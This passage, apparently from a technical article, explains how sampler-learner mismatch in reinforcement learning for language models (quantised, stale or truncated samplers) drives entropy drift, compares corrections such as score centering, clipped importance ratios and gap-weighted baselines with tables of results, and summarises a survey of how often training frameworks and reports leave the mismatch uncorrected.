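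When all rewards are zero or higher, the drift pulls the learner towards the sampler. The pull ends when the learner reaches a fixed sampler. But if the sampler copies the learner and adds an error, it moves away with every step, so the errors accumulate. Under truncation, by contrast, the pull of a low baseline weakens over time.

#### Old weights need a different correction

Score centering works poorly when the sampler's weights are stale. Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-0.6B on number puzzles for 40 steps, with three runs per setting. The quantised sampler received new weights at every step, while the stale one kept the initial weights throughout. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The model started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with an ordinary, up-to-date sampler.

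| Correction | Quantised sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Token-level importance ratios, capped at 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Score centering still measures the covariance under the sampler. This does little harm when the sampler's error stays about the same size, as it does with quantisation. When the sampler uses old weights, each update moves the policy further from it, and the remaining error feeds into the next update. Li and colleagues therefore use score centering for the numerical part of the mismatch and clipped ratios for the part caused by old weights, and they refresh the sampler when the ratios become too uneven.

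### When the group mean is enough

Han and Hu derive a rule for combining these corrections. They treat the policy gradient as a covariance between reward and score, which one can estimate by centring either of the two. A group-mean baseline centres the rewards. Because the centred rewards sum to zero, subtracting the same vector c from every response's score changes nothing:

Σ (rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − c) = Σ (rᵢ − r̄)sᵢ

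If the trainer weights each response by a single ratio for the whole sequence, the mean weighted score is one constant per prompt. The group mean already cancels the effect of that constant, even if the trainer truncates or clips the ratios, so score centering would add nothing.

With a separate ratio for each token, the mean weighted score s̄(h) depends on the prefix h, and different responses pass through different prefixes. The group mean then leaves a bias of

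Cov(r, Σ s̄(h))

where the sum runs over the prefixes of a response. With exact ratios, s̄(h) is zero everywhere and so is the bias. After truncation or clipping of the ratios, it generally isn't, so Han and Hu recommend adding score centering. The result is unbiased for any constant baseline, even with one response per prompt, though a badly chosen baseline makes it noisy.

"Unbiased" here refers to the covariance computed with the modified weights, which equals the true gradient only if the ratios are exact or the sampler matches the policy. If a trainer sets every sequence ratio to 1, the group mean is enough by this standard, but the token-level drift remains.

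### Correcting the baseline instead

A developer who can change only the advantages can use the length-weighted baseline to set N to zero. Some drift remains, because failed responses pass through prefixes where the model is less confident and the sharpness gap is larger. On a 9-billion-parameter model, the gap averaged 0.0055 per token in completed wrong responses and 0.0040 in correct ones. Wang and colleagues therefore also weight the baseline by the gap:

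b = Σ Lᵢδᵢrᵢ / Σ Lᵢδᵢ

where δᵢ is the mean gap over response i. If the gap in the example with four responses is 0.004 for the correct responses and 0.006 for the others, b is 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the length-weighted baseline. The resulting net advantage of +0.08 offsets the extra drift from the failures, so the two effects on entropy cancel to first order.

#### Accuracy after ten steps

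The 9-billion-parameter model was MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B. Wang and colleagues trained it for 20 steps with truncated sampling and no correction, then continued from that checkpoint for ten more steps in several ways, with four runs of each. In every run, they counted over-length responses as failures and also penalised long responses that were complete. Accuracy is in percent, and the held-out set contains 300 MATH problems.

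| Sampler | Baseline or correction | Held-out accuracy | AIME 2024 | Entropy change (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | Group mean | 75.3 | 36.9 | +0.215 |
| Truncated | Length-weighted | 83.5 | 48.8 | +0.016 |
| Truncated | Group mean, renormalised learner | 84.2 | 50.0 | +0.035 |
| Exact | Group mean | 84.0 | 49.6 | +0.007 |
| Exact | Length-weighted | 84.2 | 50.6 | +0.009 |

Before rounding, the held-out gains over the uncorrected rule were 8.2 points for the length-weighted baseline and 8.8 for the renormalised learner. Both gains were positive in all four runs, with 95% intervals of 4.2 to 12.1 and 2.6 to 15.1 points, respectively. The net advantage under the uncorrected rule was about −0.07, so even a slightly high baseline noticeably hurt held-out performance under truncation.

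Part of each gain may be recovery of performance lost in the first 20 steps, which used the uncorrected rule. The checkpoint scored 78.7% in a single evaluation with a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

#### A hundred steps

The remedies ranked differently in longer runs on the 2B model. These runs started at an entropy of 0.30 nats and a held-out accuracy of 44–47%, and used truncated sampling unless marked otherwise in the table. The ranges cover the individual runs.

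| Rule | Runs | Final entropy (nats) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, group mean (50 steps) | 3 | 4.4–5.5 | 0 |
| Failed, length-weighted | 3 | 4.5–6.5 | 13–37 |
| Failed, length-weighted, baseline lowered by 0.05 | 2 | 0.4–0.9 | 33–64 |
| Failed, gap-weighted | 3 | 0.20–0.29 | 65–71 |
| Renormalised learner | 2 | 0.21–0.26 | 69 |
| Failed, length-weighted, exact sampling | 2 | 0.22–0.26 | 68–71 |
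| Masked, group mean | 3 | 0.07 | 61–69 |

Setting the net advantage to zero only delayed the entropy explosion. Entropy passed 0.5 nats at step 17 with the group mean and at steps 34–35 with the length-weighted baseline. This fits Wang and colleagues' derivation, in which the push away from the sampler strengthens itself on prefixes that usually lead to failure. Lowering the baseline by a further 0.05 reduced entropy at first, but entropy was rising again by the end of both runs.

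To test whether high entropy alone causes the explosion, they divided the initial logits by 1.2, which raised the starting entropy to 0.40 nats. With truncated sampling and the length-weighted baseline, entropy exploded sooner. With exact sampling, it fell back to about 0.30 within 50 steps.

Masking had the opposite effect. Its low baseline reduced entropy to less than a quarter of the starting value, yet final accuracy was only slightly below that of the best methods. Wang and colleagues didn't measure pass@k, so it's unclear from these runs whether the masked model lost correct solutions that the others kept.

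The evidence comes from one preprint, mostly from runs on mathematics with a 2B model, and no run lasted longer than 100 steps. The preprint's controls are unusually thorough, and exact sampling removed the effect at both model sizes. But OLMo's much weaker response suggests that the same settings could do far less damage to other models.

### How common is uncorrected mismatch?

Wang and colleagues surveyed 19 trainers from 18 software frameworks, along with 123 technical reports, papers and public recipes. Most of the frameworks now sample from the full distribution at temperature 1 by default. ROLL is an exception, using a temperature of 0.95, a top-p of 0.7 and a top-k of 50 without correcting for any of them. Torchtitan's reinforcement-learning trainer will not run with top-p truncation. Several frameworks added their corrections only in 2026, and some earlier releases, including versions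 of TRL, truncated by default.

For the count of reports and recipes, they excluded 18 entries that they had collected specifically because the frameworks involved truncate by default. The other 105 divide as follows:

| Training sampler | Entries |
|---|---|
| No truncation, and the learner uses the same temperature | 46 |
| Truncation with renormalisation or score centering | 2 |
| Truncation without either correction | 5 |
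| Temperature that the learner does not apply | 2 |
| Not disclosed | 50 |

Of the 55 entries that disclose their sampler, 7 (13%) train with an uncorrected mismatch. Importance ratios don't count as a correction in the survey, which is consistent with the finding that they remove almost none of the drift.

This share is weak evidence about the largest models, because most of their technical reports are among the 50 that don't disclose the sampler. Depending on the samplers used in those 50, the true share among the 105 could be from 7% to 54%. The entries are also not a random sample of training runs, since a single recipe may represent thousands of runs or none.

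Wang and colleagues read the frameworks' source code without running it. Their reading reflects the default settings, and a user's own settings could create or remove a mismatch. The survey also covers only truncation and temperature, so the 46 entries with matching settings may still have used different numerical engines or old weights. It doesn't record how each project handled over-length responses, so it can't show whether the baseline raised or lowered entropy in the seven mismatched cases.
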